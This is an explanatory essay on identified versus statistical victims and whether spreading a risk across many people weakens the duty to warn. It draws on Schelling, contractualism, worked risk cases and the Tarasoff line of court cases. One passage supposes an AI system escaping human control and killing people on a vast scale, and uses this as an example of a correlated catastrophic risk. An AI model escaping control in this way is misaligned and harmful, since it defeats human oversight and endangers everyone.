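# Identified and statistical victims, and the duty to warn of risks spread across everyone

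## Identified people, statistical people and three ways a risk can be spread

"The Life You Save May Be Your Own", a 1968 essay by the American economist Thomas Schelling on the value of preventing a death, contrasts an individual life with a statistical life through two imagined public appeals. In the first, a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and strangers swamp the post office with small change. In the second, people hear that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise, though by a barely perceptible amount. Schelling expected that not many would "drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks". The girl would gain a few months at most, and the hospitals' decline may well take away more life than that, but nobody can identify the people who would die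 because of it.

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, describe a real case like the girl's. In 1987, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours trapped in a well, and her family received over $700,000 in donations in the months after her rescue. They point out that it is hard to raise that much money for preventive health care that could save far more children. The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to help identified victims more than statistical ones. Philosophers disagree about whether people ought to behave this way.

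Schelling's two appeals are for money, but the same contrast arises when someone who knows of a danger has to decide whether to warn others. An engineer who sees that a lift cable is about to snap with somebody inside will feel bound to shout. If the engineer learns instead that a fault in a million lifts gives every rider a tiny extra chance of dying, they may feel less bound to speak, even if the second fault will kill more people. Catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk that AI causes death or loss on a very large scale, up to human extinction, is an extreme case of this kind because everybody is exposed to it. Does spreading a danger across many people weaken the duty to warn of it, or only the feeling of duty?

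### Who counts as identified

Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015), in the essay collection *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, define the effect as a greater inclination to assist, and to avoid harming, people "identified as those at high risk of great harm" than people who face similar harm but have not yet been identified. By this definition, people count as identified if they are known to be at high risk, whether or not anyone knows their names or faces.

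The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, imagines a mine collapse that has trapped one miner, who will certainly die without a rescue. The rescue would use up the money for safety improvements that would cut the risk of death by almost one percentage point for each of 100 other miners. Either option would save about one life on average. Stefánsson calls the trapped miner identified because that miner is already at high risk, and the others statistical because they are not yet at high risk. The 100 miners are therefore statistical even though the company has their names on its payroll, and the trapped miner would still be identified if the rescuers heard only knocking behind the rock and had no idea who was there.

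An identified victim is a person already singled out as the one at high risk, whether or not anyone knows their name. A statistical victim is whoever turns out to suffer the harm among many people who each face a small risk. A concentrated risk is a high probability of harm that falls on one person or a few. A diffuse risk is any risk spread thinly over many people.

Jenni and Loewenstein place statistical and identified victims on a continuum that runs from small risks across a whole population to certain death for every member of a group. If 120 people are likely to die in a plane crash this year, they are 120 out of the millions who fly, but once a plane has gone down with 120 aboard, they are 120 out of 120. Where a risk falls on the continuum depends largely on which group the deaths are counted against, and that choice can be arbitrary. They see little sense in treating a disease that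 kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population differently from one that can strike anyone and kills a tenth of the population.

There is also more than one kind of ignorance about who the victim will be. Two thought experiments by the philosopher Michael Otsuka, which Steuwer (2021) discusses in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, cover all of them. In the first, called Dust, a comet is bringing a pathogen that will kill millions, and the government has two ways to stop it. One releases a hazard over Florida that will cause Bob Johnson, a resident of Boca Raton, to lose a leg. The other sends a dust cloud over California, where exactly one of forty million people will die because of a genetic predisposition that nobody can trace in time. In the second, called Wheel, the danger to Californians is a gigantic roulette wheel in the sky that drops a ball on exactly one person, purely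 by chance.

Bob Johnson is identified beforehand. If the government chooses California, the person who dies is unidentified at the moment of choice but identifiable afterwards, since there will be a body. If the government chooses Florida instead, the Californian it saves in Dust is the one with the predisposition. Perhaps no test will ever find that person, who is unidentifiable because of the limits of what anyone can know. In Wheel, there is no fact about which Californian was saved, because the wheel never spun and nothing settles where the ball would have landed. Some philosophers use "statistical" only for this last situation. The broader and more usual sense covers everyone whom the decision-maker could not pick out in advance, and psychologists have generally not distinguished the different kinds in their scenarios.

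The finer distinctions matter for warnings because the people a warning saves are often of the last two kinds. After a mass vaccination, there is probably no fact about which children would have died without it. The same goes for a notice about a dangerous stretch of road. If the notice works, nobody can identify the drivers who would have crashed, but without it, the victims would be known by name by the end of the year.

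### How warning differs from rescue

A duty to warn is an obligation to tell people about a danger one knows of, or to tell those who can protect them. Most of the philosophical examples concern rescue or treatment, and may not fully apply to warnings.

Rescue is usually expensive, and Stefánsson's mine poses a problem only because money spent on the trapped miner can't be spent on everyone else's safety. Warning people tends to be cheap, and warning one person seldom leaves less for warning the next. A broadcast to ten million people costs little more than a broadcast to ten thousand. Someone who knows of two dangers, one concentrated and one diffuse, can therefore often warn of both instead of having to choose, as in the mine.

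The same issue can also arise in another form because attention is limited. Rheingold and Feinglass (1997) were responding in part to comments on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American liability law. The comments suggested altering the traditional duty to warn customers where a warning would cause "information overload", where the danger is open and obvious, or where it threatens only a small percentage of potential customers. The last suggestion comes close to the view that a danger may affect too few people to be worth everyone's attention.

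A warning also leaves people to decide how to respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. City officials must remove hazardous waste from a site near people's homes, because leaving it there would be much more dangerous. The work will release enough chemicals to damage the lungs of anyone directly exposed, but people who stay indoors and away from the site will not be seriously harmed. The officials cannot evacuate the city, so they send leaflets to every household, make announcements on radio and television, and put barriers round the site. One resident, whom the encyclopedia calls Curious, is intrigued by all this, climbs the barriers to see what is happening, and breathes in a dangerous dose. The officials had warned her, but to rescue her, someone would have had to hold her back.

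Critics of Scanlon have proposed a variant in which the officials know that removing the waste in secret would injure fewer people, because warnings attract people like Curious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the intuitive answer is still that they should warn people, even though more will get hurt. If that is right, the value of a warning does not depend only on how many injuries it prevents. People have reason to want some control over the risks they run, and officials who hide a danger take that control away.

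To use that control, the people warned need something they can do. LawShelf, a provider of college-level law courses, lists what an adequate product warning generally includes: the nature of the hazard, clear instructions for avoiding it, and what may happen to those who ignore the instructions. Instructions for avoiding the hazard are easy to write for a toxic site but much harder for a danger that nobody can escape alone. A warning about such a danger has to reach people who can remove the cause, such as a regulator or a company's board, or enough members of the public to press them into doing so. This is why the second half of the definition covers telling those who can protect the people at risk.

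### Three cases with 100 expected deaths

Three invented cases separate the things that vary when a danger is spread across people. In all three, somebody knows of the danger, a warning would work, and the burden of giving it is the same.

In case A, 100 particular people will die unless someone warns them. The person who knows of the danger can pick them out.

In case B, 10 million people each face an independent risk of 1 in 100,000, so knowing one person's outcome would not help predict another's. An example would be a contaminant that kills one user in 100,000, more or less at random.

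In case C, the same 10 million people face a single 1 in 100,000 chance that they all die. Otherwise, nobody dies.

The expected number of deaths is the number of people at risk multiplied by the probability of death for each. It comes out the same every time:

- A: 100 × 1 = 100
- B: 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100
- C: 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

The expected number of deaths is an average over possible outcomes, and those outcomes differ greatly between B and C. In B, each person survives with probability 0.99999, so the chance that all 10 million survive is 0.99999 raised to the power of 10 million, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. It is therefore almost certain that somebody will die. The toll is also easy to predict. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results fall from the average, is about 10, so about nineteen times in twenty the number of dead will lie between 80 and 120. In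 C, the chance that nobody dies is 99,999 in 100,000, or 99.999%. The average of 100 deaths can never occur, since the toll is either zero or 10 million, and the standard deviation is over 31,000.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 100 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Risk to each | Certain death | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that nobody dies | None | About 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 99.999% |
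| Likely toll | 100 | Roughly 80 to 120 | 0 |

Each of the 10 million people has the same small chance of dying in B as in C, so nobody could tell from that chance alone which case they were in. The cases differ only in how one person's death is correlated with another's.

Independent risks do not guarantee a victim. In Guns, another thought experiment from Steuwer's article, an automated gun is pointed at each of forty million Californians, and each gun has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing. The expected toll is one death, but there is a 37% chance that everyone lives. There is a 63% chance that at least one person dies, a 26% chance that at least two do and an 8% chance that at least three do. A death is nearly certain in B because the risks are independent and the expected toll is 100. If the population or the risk were small enough, B would become a case where most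 likely nobody dies, as in C.

Public health officials routinely deal with risks like B. Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, credits the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose with showing how much they matter. Most people have a middling level of a risk factor such as cholesterol and a low chance of dying from it, but there are so many of them that they often account for more deaths than the few people at high risk. Kelleher gives the example of a population of 300 million in which each person has a 2-in-10-million chance of catching and dying of some disease. Halving that chance lowers each person's risk by 1 in 10 million, about the risk that an average American accepts on an average car trip, and prevents 30 expected deaths. Kelleher lists health information campaigns, which are often warnings, among the measures that can work in this way.

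Case C has had less attention. In *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017) observe that ethical discussion has compared identified lives with statistical ones but largely ignored differences among the statistical ones. They call lives like those in B predictable, because one can forecast fairly accurately how many will be lost, and lives like those in C unpredictable, because they depend on an unlikely event and most likely no one will be harmed. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group where Cotton-Barratt was a fellow, summarised the contrast as one between many small independent events and a single improbable catastrophe. Lipsitch and colleagues argue that people usually take less care over unpredictable lives. Anyone who warns of a risk like C will almost always seem afterwards to have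 raised a false alarm, which would help to explain such a pattern.

Catastrophic AI risk resembles C. If an AI system escaped human control and killed people on a vast scale, most of them would die from the same chain of events, and if that chain never began, nobody would die from it. The resemblance is imperfect. The figure of one in 100,000 is there to make the arithmetic easy and is not an estimate of the danger from AI, on which researchers disagree very widely. A catastrophe might also kill a large part of the population but not everyone, so the outcomes are not strictly all or nothing. And when the group at risk is humanity, the person giving the warning belongs to it, which need not be true in C. AI can also cause the other two kinds of harm, to people one could name today and to scattered people whom nobody could identify beforehand.

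### Complaints, and when to judge them

One way to compare the cases is by expected deaths. Many philosophers think the comparison should instead depend on what each person could say on their own behalf. The best-known theory of this kind is contractualism, which Scanlon developed most fully in the 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. On this theory, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. So a person who knows of a danger and stays silent does wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits such silence.

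A complaint is one person's objection to a principle or an act, and it is as strong as the burden that the principle or act would put on that person. A complaint alone does not make it reasonable to reject a principle, because every alternative may burden somebody else more. Steuwer describes a natural way to decide, which is to find the largest complaint against each option and choose the option whose largest complaint is smallest.

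That procedure rules out aggregation, the adding up of many people's smaller claims so that together they outweigh one larger claim. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being that results, routinely aggregate. Scanlon argues against it with the example of Jones, a worker who has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save Jones is to interrupt the signal for about fifteen minutes, while millions of people want to watch a World Cup match. The viewers' combined annoyance might outweigh Jones's pain, but no single viewer's complaint comes close to it. Philosophers disagree about whether contractualists can do without aggregation altogether, since most people also think that a lifeguard who can save either five swimmers or one should save the five.

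With risks there is a further choice to make, about the point from which to judge a complaint. To judge ex ante is to look at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so that a possible harm counts for less the less probable it is. To judge ex post is to look at the harms people end up suffering in the possible outcomes, without that discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Bob, who lives in a large city, gains a great deal from his own and other people's driving, and dies one morning when a car hits him through no fault of the driver. Ex ante, Bob faced a tiny risk in exchange for large and nearly certain benefits, and had little to complain of. Ex post, a rule that permits driving cost Bob his life, and no other resident would have lost nearly as much from a ban. (Jenni and Loewenstein use the same pair of terms more simply, for decisions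 that people take before or after the accident that creates the danger.)

In case A, it makes no difference whether we assess complaints ex ante or ex post, because each of the 100 people faces certain death and there is no uncertainty to discount for. In B it makes a very large difference. Ex ante, each of the 10 million people has only a slight complaint, because the complaint about death is discounted by a factor of 100,000. Ex post, about 100 people will have died because they weren't warned, and each of them has a complaint as strong as any in A. In C, each person's ex ante complaint is the same as in B, but ex post there will most likely be nobody with a complaint.

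## The view that equal expected deaths create equal duties to warn

One answer is that whether victims can be identified has no moral weight of its own. A warning matters because of the deaths it can be expected to prevent. Cases A and B both involve 100 expected deaths, so on this view the reason to warn is equally strong in each.

The bioethicists Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler gave a well-known defence of this position in 2009, when they wrote about the long-term funding of HIV/AIDS programmes, in which treating patients competes with preventing new infections. They rejected several reasons for putting treatment first even where prevention would save more people. *Treatment, Prevention, and Bad Bioethics* (2012), a blog post that takes their side, quotes their central claim that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved".

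Macklin and Cowan came to the opposite conclusion in *Given Financial Constraints, It Would Be Unethical to Divert Antiretroviral Drugs* (2012). Antiretroviral drugs could by then prevent infection as well as treat it, so where they were scarce, a pill for a healthy person at risk might mean one fewer for a patient. Macklin and Cowan argued that patients need the drugs more urgently and are worse off than healthy people, and they also appealed to the "rule of rescue". The medical ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the phrase in 1986 for the imperative that makes people throw ropes to the drowning and send out search parties for the snowbound. Jonsen thought it morally important but added that it seems to grow into a compulsion "more instinctive than rational" (quoted in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*).

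Brock and Wikler separate the rule as a description of how people behave from the rule as a moral principle. Nearly everyone feels the pull, but that alone does not make it right to let more people die. (The philosopher Johann Frick has since argued that being identified does give the sick some priority.)

### The argument from ignorance

A patient dying of AIDS is worse off today than a healthy person who might catch HIV. Brock and Wikler reply that without prevention some of those healthy people will catch it, fall ill and need treatment to stay alive, so they differ from today's patients only in when they become that badly off.

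The same reasoning applies to case B, where a contaminant puts 10 million people at an independent risk of 1 in 100,000 each:

1. If nobody warns them, about 100 of the 10 million will die.
2. Each of the 100 will be a particular person, who loses as much as anyone in case A.
3. If somebody handed the person who knows of the danger a list of the 100 names, that person would have the same duty as in case A.
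4. The list would not change who dies or how much they lose. The duty must therefore have been just as strong before it arrived.

The fourth step is the most open to doubt, because what people ought to do depends on what they know. Nobody has a duty to warn of a danger they could not have discovered. But in case B the person already knows that about 100 people will die and that a warning would save them. Knowing their names would only let the person telephone 100 people instead of broadcasting to 10 million.

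In *Risking Life and Limb*, Otsuka reaches a similar result by discounting complaints according to how unlikely it is that anyone will suffer the harm, rather than how unlikely each individual is to suffer it. In case B it is practically certain that someone will die, so the complaint against silence keeps almost all its force.

This view compares 100 deaths with 100 deaths, so a person can hold it without accepting that enough headaches could outweigh a death. Kelleher explains that Brock and Wikler can compare claims one at a time and still favour prevention, because on their account several future patients each have a claim as strong as one present patient's.

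The argument does not cover case C, the single 1 in 100,000 chance that all 10 million people die, because most likely nobody will die in C and so there will be no list of victims, even a hidden one. Anyone who thinks C creates an equal duty needs a different argument.

### The argument from policy over time

Favouring an identified person once may do little harm, but a public body that always does so will let more people die. In the 1980s Oregon tried to move some public health money from treatments such as transplants to services such as prenatal care for poor women. Moore (1996), in *Caring for Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, describes a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia who had to appeal to the public for money after the state refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant. His death drew national attention. The babies whom prenatal care might have helped got no such attention, because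 nobody could identify them. Moore points out that once a budget is fixed, patients who ask for expensive treatment are in effect asking the state to withhold care from people like these babies.

*Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* calls a tendency to disregard opportunity costs (what else the money could have done) one of the most conspicuous features of the rule of rescue. The rule also favors people who get publicity. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* quotes McKie and Richardson, who ask why people "lucky enough or manipulative enough to attract media attention" should have a special claim on resources.

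Suppose a country of 10 million people has a fixed sum each year that can either save 100 identified patients or pay for a public warning that prevents 150 deaths among everyone else. If the government always chooses the patients, 2,000 more people will die over forty years than if it always pays for the warning. Spread over the whole population, that is an extra 1 in 5,000 chance of death for each person. Anyone who didn't yet know whether they would be one of the patients or one of the people saved by the warning would have reason to choose the warning.

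In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), the philosopher Caspar Hare gives a general reason for respecting that choice. When dealing with one person alone, it is fine to act in that person's expected interests, and dealing with a group may amount to many such dealings at once. Hare concludes that one should do what is best in expectation for everybody.

This argument can extend to case C. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a choice between saving 100 Texans from certain death and removing a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed. The expected number of deaths is 800 in New York and 100 in Texas. Somebody who refuses to add up different people's claims might seem bound to save the Texans. Francis credits Otsuka with pointing out that a government might still justify protecting New York, even though doing so would probably save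 nobody, because a policy of saving the greater expected number would be in each person's interests beforehand.

The argument depends on people not knowing which position they will be in. Someone who already has leukaemia has good reason to prefer the rule that favours patients, and may ask why a choice that everyone would have made in ignorance should bind them now. The argument also counts against favouring identified victims only where doing so leads to more deaths overall. It gives no preference between 100 deaths in A and 100 in B, which is the result defenders of equal duties want.

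Kelleher recounts a thought experiment by the bioethicist Tony Hope about the small individual risks that make such policies look harmless. A miner is trapped, and the more people join the rescue party, the safer each of them is. With 100 rescuers, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 0.1. With 100,000 rescuers, each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance, but about ten of them will die to save one miner. Each rescuer has a selfish reason to prefer the larger party, but Hope thinks it would be wrong to organise it.

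Kelleher objects that the rescuers take on a new risk, while a health service that pays for dialysis instead of prevention leaves other people with the risk they already had. Many people think that harming is worse than failing to help. The same distinction applies to warnings. A company that sold the contaminant and keeps quiet resembles the officer who sends out the rescue party more than a passing chemist who detects the contaminant does. But this difference depends on who caused the danger, and it would remain if the victims were identified.

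### Urgency, certainty and the chance of success

Identified victims often have a stronger claim to help, for reasons consistent with this view. Their danger tends to be closer and more certain, and it is often clearer what would save them. Each of these differences can affect how many deaths a warning prevents.

Urgency can be a reason to warn one group first. If the 100 people in case A will die by midnight, while the contaminant in case B will kill its victims over the coming year, the person who knows of both dangers should telephone the 100 tonight and publish the notice in the morning. Brock and Wikler defend priority for urgent cases on the same grounds, arguing that it helps more people during a temporary shortage because the less urgent can safely wait. If there will only ever be one chance to warn, nobody can safely wait, so this reason no longer applies.

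Doubt about whether a danger is real lowers the expected number of deaths. If there is an even chance that the contaminant is harmless, case B has 50 expected deaths instead of 100, so the duty to warn is weaker than in case A.

The chance that a warning works may matter most in practice. If nine in ten people in case A heed their warning, it saves 90 lives. In case B, people who hear that their risk is 1 in 100,000 may not act, and if only one in ten does, the warning prevents about 10 deaths. Geoffrey Rose, the epidemiologist whose work on small risks Kelleher builds on, called this problem the "prevention paradox": a measure can do a great deal for a population while offering very little to any one member. Kelleher thinks people may be reasonable to ignore such small risks.

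Cases A and B therefore create equal duties only if the warnings work equally well and impose the same total burden, including the trouble that 10 million people would have to take. Most of the difference disappears if the person who knows about the contaminant can tell a regulator who will remove it, because one successful warning then protects everyone.

### When nobody in particular was saved

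The argument from ignorance relied on there being a hidden list of the people who would die, but in some cases there may be no such list. If deaths in case B happen purely by chance and a warning prevents them all, there is no fact about which 100 people would have died without it.

Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, starts with wrongs that have an obvious victim, such as feeding somebody contaminated meat or ignoring their SOS. On a personal web page, Hare says the paper is about whether people who don't give to charity can console themselves with the thought that no person is worse off for it.

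Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, explains Hare's reasoning with an example of five women in danger. If nobody acts, Alice will die, and so will one of the other four. A rescuer can save Alice or the other victim, but not both. Saving Alice is very good for her. If chance alone would have picked the victim among the other four, the second rescue raises each woman's chance of survival from 75% to 100%, but it is not true of any of them that she would have died without it, so the rescue is only quite good for each of them. Hare holds that, other things being equal, one should do something very good for one person rather than something quite good for four, so the rescuer should save Alice.

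By the same reasoning, there would be a stronger reason to warn in case A than in case B, since the warning would save 100 particular people instead of making 10 million people very slightly safer. Hare does not think the difference is large, and concludes that the obligation to aid two merely statistical people is stronger than the obligation to aid one identified person. On this account, identification might decide between two warnings that would prevent the same number of deaths, but it could not outweigh twice as many deaths. This leaves open whether 101 deaths in case B would outweigh 100 in case A.

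When a warning succeeds, there is no fact about whom it saved, but that is little consolation to somebody who stays silent. If nobody gives a warning, the people who die will be identifiable, and if a warning would have removed the danger completely, all of them would have lived. The exception is a warning that would only have reduced the risk, where there might be no fact about which of the dead it would have saved.

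Żuradzki accepts that Hare's distinction is precise but finds it morally arbitrary. In his example, doctors must choose between two vaccines for a million children with a deadly virus. One saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other completely cures all but about 1,000, who die. If the second vaccine fails by chance, Hare's principles give the doctors an extra reason to use it. If it fails only in children with a rare gene that no test can yet detect, the principles give no such reason. Either way, the doctors know equally little and about the same number of children die. The same difficulty arises with the contaminant in case B, which might kill at random or might kill people with an undiscovered susceptibility. It would be strange if the strength of the duty to warn depended on which.

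Otsuka thinks the case for preventing the greater harm is hardly weaker when there is no fact about who the victim would be. That seems right, but then the third step of the argument from ignorance needs repair, because it imagines a list that could not exist. It is safer to drop the list and rely on the near certainty that some people will die than to rescue the step by asking what somebody who knew everything would want. Hare (2011) argues in *Obligation and Regret When There Is No Fact of the Matter* that what such a person would want can differ from what there is most reason to do.

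### Does it matter how the risk is distributed?

The main objection is that counting expected deaths ignores how the risk is distributed. Without a warning, everyone in case A will die, while almost everyone in case B will survive. The philosopher Norman Daniels, whose argument Kelleher discusses, imagines 1,000 pills that can either cure one dying patient or remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of death from each of 1,000 other people. Either use prevents one expected death, but Daniels believes the obligation to the patient is stronger because the concentration of risk matters morally. This view reflects a concern for fairness in how chances are distributed.

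Brock and Wikler would answer that someone among the 1,000 will later be as badly off as the patient is now. Kelleher finds this unconvincing, because it makes the strength of a claim depend on what eventually happens. Suppose a doctor cures one person's headache instead of helping another who has a 99% chance of dying, and the second person survives by luck. If only the outcome counted, the survivor would have had no claim to help and nothing to complain of, which is hard to believe.

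Kelleher nevertheless defends prevention, with a case about two automated firing squads. The first has a gun aimed at one prisoner. The second will shoot one of 1,000 prisoners, to be chosen at random. Only one squad can be stopped in time. The lone prisoner faces certain death and each of the others faces a 1 in 1,000 risk, yet Kelleher sees no reason why one must stop the first squad rather than the second. Kelleher is unsure how much weight to put on this intuition, and people who share Daniels's view of the pills may not have it.

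The objection weakens as the difference in expected deaths grows. Francis describes a choice between saving Ted, a Californian who is otherwise certain to die, and saving the 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick to die from a population of eight million. Each New Yorker's risk is only 1 in 10,000, but Francis argues that this cannot justify saving Ted and letting 800 people die. Daniels also allows that the concentration of risk may matter so little that it only breaks ties. In that case, it could decide which group to telephone first, but it could hardly excuse failing to warn the other.

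## The view that a duty to warn is owed to particular people, and how courts apply it

Some philosophers think the strictness of a duty to warn depends on who is owed the warning. On their view, someone who can save a particular person must do so, while someone who could make the public slightly safer has a good reason to act but may choose when and how, and may sometimes do something else instead. Adding up expected deaths measures how much good a warning can do, but not who is owed it. California courts have drawn a similar line between threats to people a therapist could identify and threats to people nobody could identify.

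Philosophers often describe this as the difference between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty requires a specific act, such as repaying a friend on the agreed day. An imperfect duty requires people to take some goal seriously but lets them decide how to pursue it. The usual example is beneficence, the duty to do good to others. Someone who gives to a cancer charity has not wronged the people a malaria charity would have saved with the same money.

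### Why a determinate person might have a stronger claim

In *Distance, Determinacy and the Duty to Aid* (2001), Violetta Igneski used the distinction to explain why most people think they must pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond even if it ruins their clothes, but few think they must send the price of the clothes to famine relief. Peter Singer had argued in 1972 that there is no moral difference between the two cases, and Frances Kamm had defended the idea that distance could make one. Igneski thinks the difference depends on how determinate the situation is. At the pond, a particular child is in danger and there is a particular thing to do about it, so the duty leaves no room for choice. A famine leaves open whom to help, how to help them and how much to give. She concludes that rescue is a perfect duty and famine relief an imperfect one.

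In case A, the 100 people who will die without a warning are identifiable, like the child in the pond. In case B, a contaminant exposes each of 10 million people to a 1 in 100,000 risk, and nobody can identify who will be harmed. Anyone who knows about the contaminant would have a good reason to publish a notice, but perhaps none of the 10 million could demand one.

James (2013), in *When Helping the Victim Matters More Than Helping a Victim*, defends the same line on different grounds, arguing that determinate people "have a special claim on us grounded in fairness". In one of his cases, about half of the 1,000 passengers on a cruise liner can survive, and passenger no. 1,000 has become separated from the rest. One option guarantees this passenger's survival but slightly lowers the chances of the other 999. One more of them dies as a result, but even afterwards nobody can say who, because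 no determinate person was lost. James thinks the 999 have little to complain of, since their chances are close to even either way and the change is barely noticeable, while passenger no. 1,000 would have a great deal to complain of if the decision went the other way.

James contrasts the liner with a well-known example in which a landmine lies somewhere in a field where 100 labourers are about to work. Nobody knows who will step on it until someone does. Keeping quiet about a danger is usually like the landmine case, because the people who die for lack of a warning can be named afterwards. The liner is a better model for choosing between two rescues than for deciding whether to warn.

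Igneski's argument is also hard to apply to warnings because it relies on knowing both who is in danger and what to do, which usually go together in a rescue. In case B nobody knows who will die, but it is clear what to do. Famine relief leaves people free to choose partly because there are thousands of charities and millions of possible donors. With a warning, often only one person or company knows about the danger, and nothing else they might do would substitute for telling people. It would be odd if giving generously to a malaria charity that year excused a chemist for keeping quiet about the contaminant.

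The warning could be owed to each of the 10 million people who use the contaminated product, even though it is not yet settled which of them will die. Each could decide to stop using it. If people have a claim to some control over the risks they run, as Scanlon's toxic waste example suggests, then everyone exposed has that claim, and failing to warn them wrongs the survivors as well as those who die. The claim may still be weak when the risk to each person is tiny.

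Rulli and Millum (2016), in *Rescuing the Duty to Rescue*, doubt that philosophers understand the strict duty to rescue well enough to base much on it. They separate the duty of easy rescue, which binds individuals who can save someone from serious harm at little cost, from the rule of rescue, under which institutions give priority to identified people in peril. They conclude that the rule of rescue is indefensible. They take the duty of easy rescue more seriously, but they think it remains unsettled how much that duty can demand and whom and what it covers. If so, the pond case alone does not show that people who have not yet fallen in are outside the duty.

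They also point to two duties that bioethicists have discussed less, an institutional duty of easy rescue and a professional duty to rescue. These fit warnings well, because people who learn of a diffuse danger usually learn of it at work. A lifeguard is responsible for everybody on the beach, including swimmers who are not yet in trouble. If a food inspector finds a poisoned batch and stays silent, it is a poor excuse that no particular customer had a right to be told, because the job is to protect customers the inspector will never meet.

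### A threat to one woman

The law in most American states starts from a much narrower duty than any of these philosophers would accept. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an earlier edition of the summary of liability law that Rheingold and Feinglass discuss, gives the example of a blind man about to step in front of a car. A bystander who could stop him with a word, and says nothing, is not liable. An identified victim is therefore not enough to create a legal duty, even when a warning would take very little effort. The duty usually also requires a special relationship with either the person in danger or the person who is dangerous.

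The most famous exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital, in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, decided he was rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. The head of Moore's department then directed that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

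The Supreme Court of California held that when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. That might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The therapist's relationship with Poddar, the patient, was enough to create this duty, even though the therapist had no relationship with Tarasoff, the victim. The judges compared therapists to doctors, who may have to warn the people around a patient with an infectious disease.

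The defendants replied that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and that patients will not speak freely if therapists may repeat what they hear. The court accepted that some warnings would be unnecessary and called this "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". On confidentiality, it wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Neither answer depends on the victim being identifiable. False alarms are worth tolerating because lives are at stake, which is equally true when the patient has not yet chosen a victim.

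The court did not require the patient to have named the victim. In a footnote, the judges said that it may be unreasonable to expect a therapist to interrogate a patient or investigate to learn the victim's identity, but that sometimes "a moment's reflection" will reveal it. Tarasoff was an identified victim in this report's sense because Poddar had already singled her out.

### A threat to any child in the neighbourhood

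Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court considered a killing whose victim nobody had identified beforehand. The county had released a juvenile offender on temporary leave to his mother's home, and within a day he killed a boy who lived a few doors away. The complaint alleged that officials knew he was likely to attack young children, and that he had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood if they released him, without saying which one. The boy's parents argued that the county should have warned the police, the families nearby or the offender's mother.

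The majority held that the county had no such duty. The offender had threatened a section of the public and not any particular person, and the judges thought that a general warning would achieve very little because parents already tell their children to beware of strangers and people already lock their doors. The authorities release large numbers of offenders, and if they warned the public about each one who had a violent history and had made a general threat, they would produce "a cacophony of warnings" that people would soon ignore. Such warnings might also make it harder for offenders to start again. The majority added that a county might well be liable where it could effectively warn a readily identifiable victim or group of victims.

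Most of this is about whether a warning would work, which matters just as much to somebody who counts expected deaths. The conclusion depends on the facts of each case, not on a rule about naming the victim. Suppose the offender was certain to kill one of 100 young children who lived within easy reach. Each child would have faced a risk of 1 in 100, a thousand times the risk in case B. Parents who learned that a particular person a few doors away had threatened to kill a child could have taken more useful precautions than repeating their advice about strangers.

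The offender was also identifiable, even though his victim was not, and someone could have kept watch on him without knowing which child was in danger. Justice Mathew Tobriner, who had written the majority opinion in *Tarasoff*, dissented partly because the county released the offender into his mother's custody and could have warned her. Warning one person would not have created a cacophony of warnings. The majority doubted that telling her would have done much good, but that guess about one parent cannot support a general rule.

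In 1985, California's legislature wrote the narrower approach into statute. Under the law, therapists could be liable for failing to protect others only if the patient had told them of a serious threat of physical violence against a "reasonably identifiable victim or victims".

### When the victim only has to be foreseeable

The Supreme Court of Washington has taken a wider view. In *Petersen v. State* (1983), a state hospital had released a psychiatric patient with a history of drug use, who ran a red light five days later and injured a woman in another car. No one could have known beforehand which driver the patient would injure, but the court held that the patient's psychiatrist had a duty to take reasonable precautions to protect anyone the patient might foreseeably endanger.

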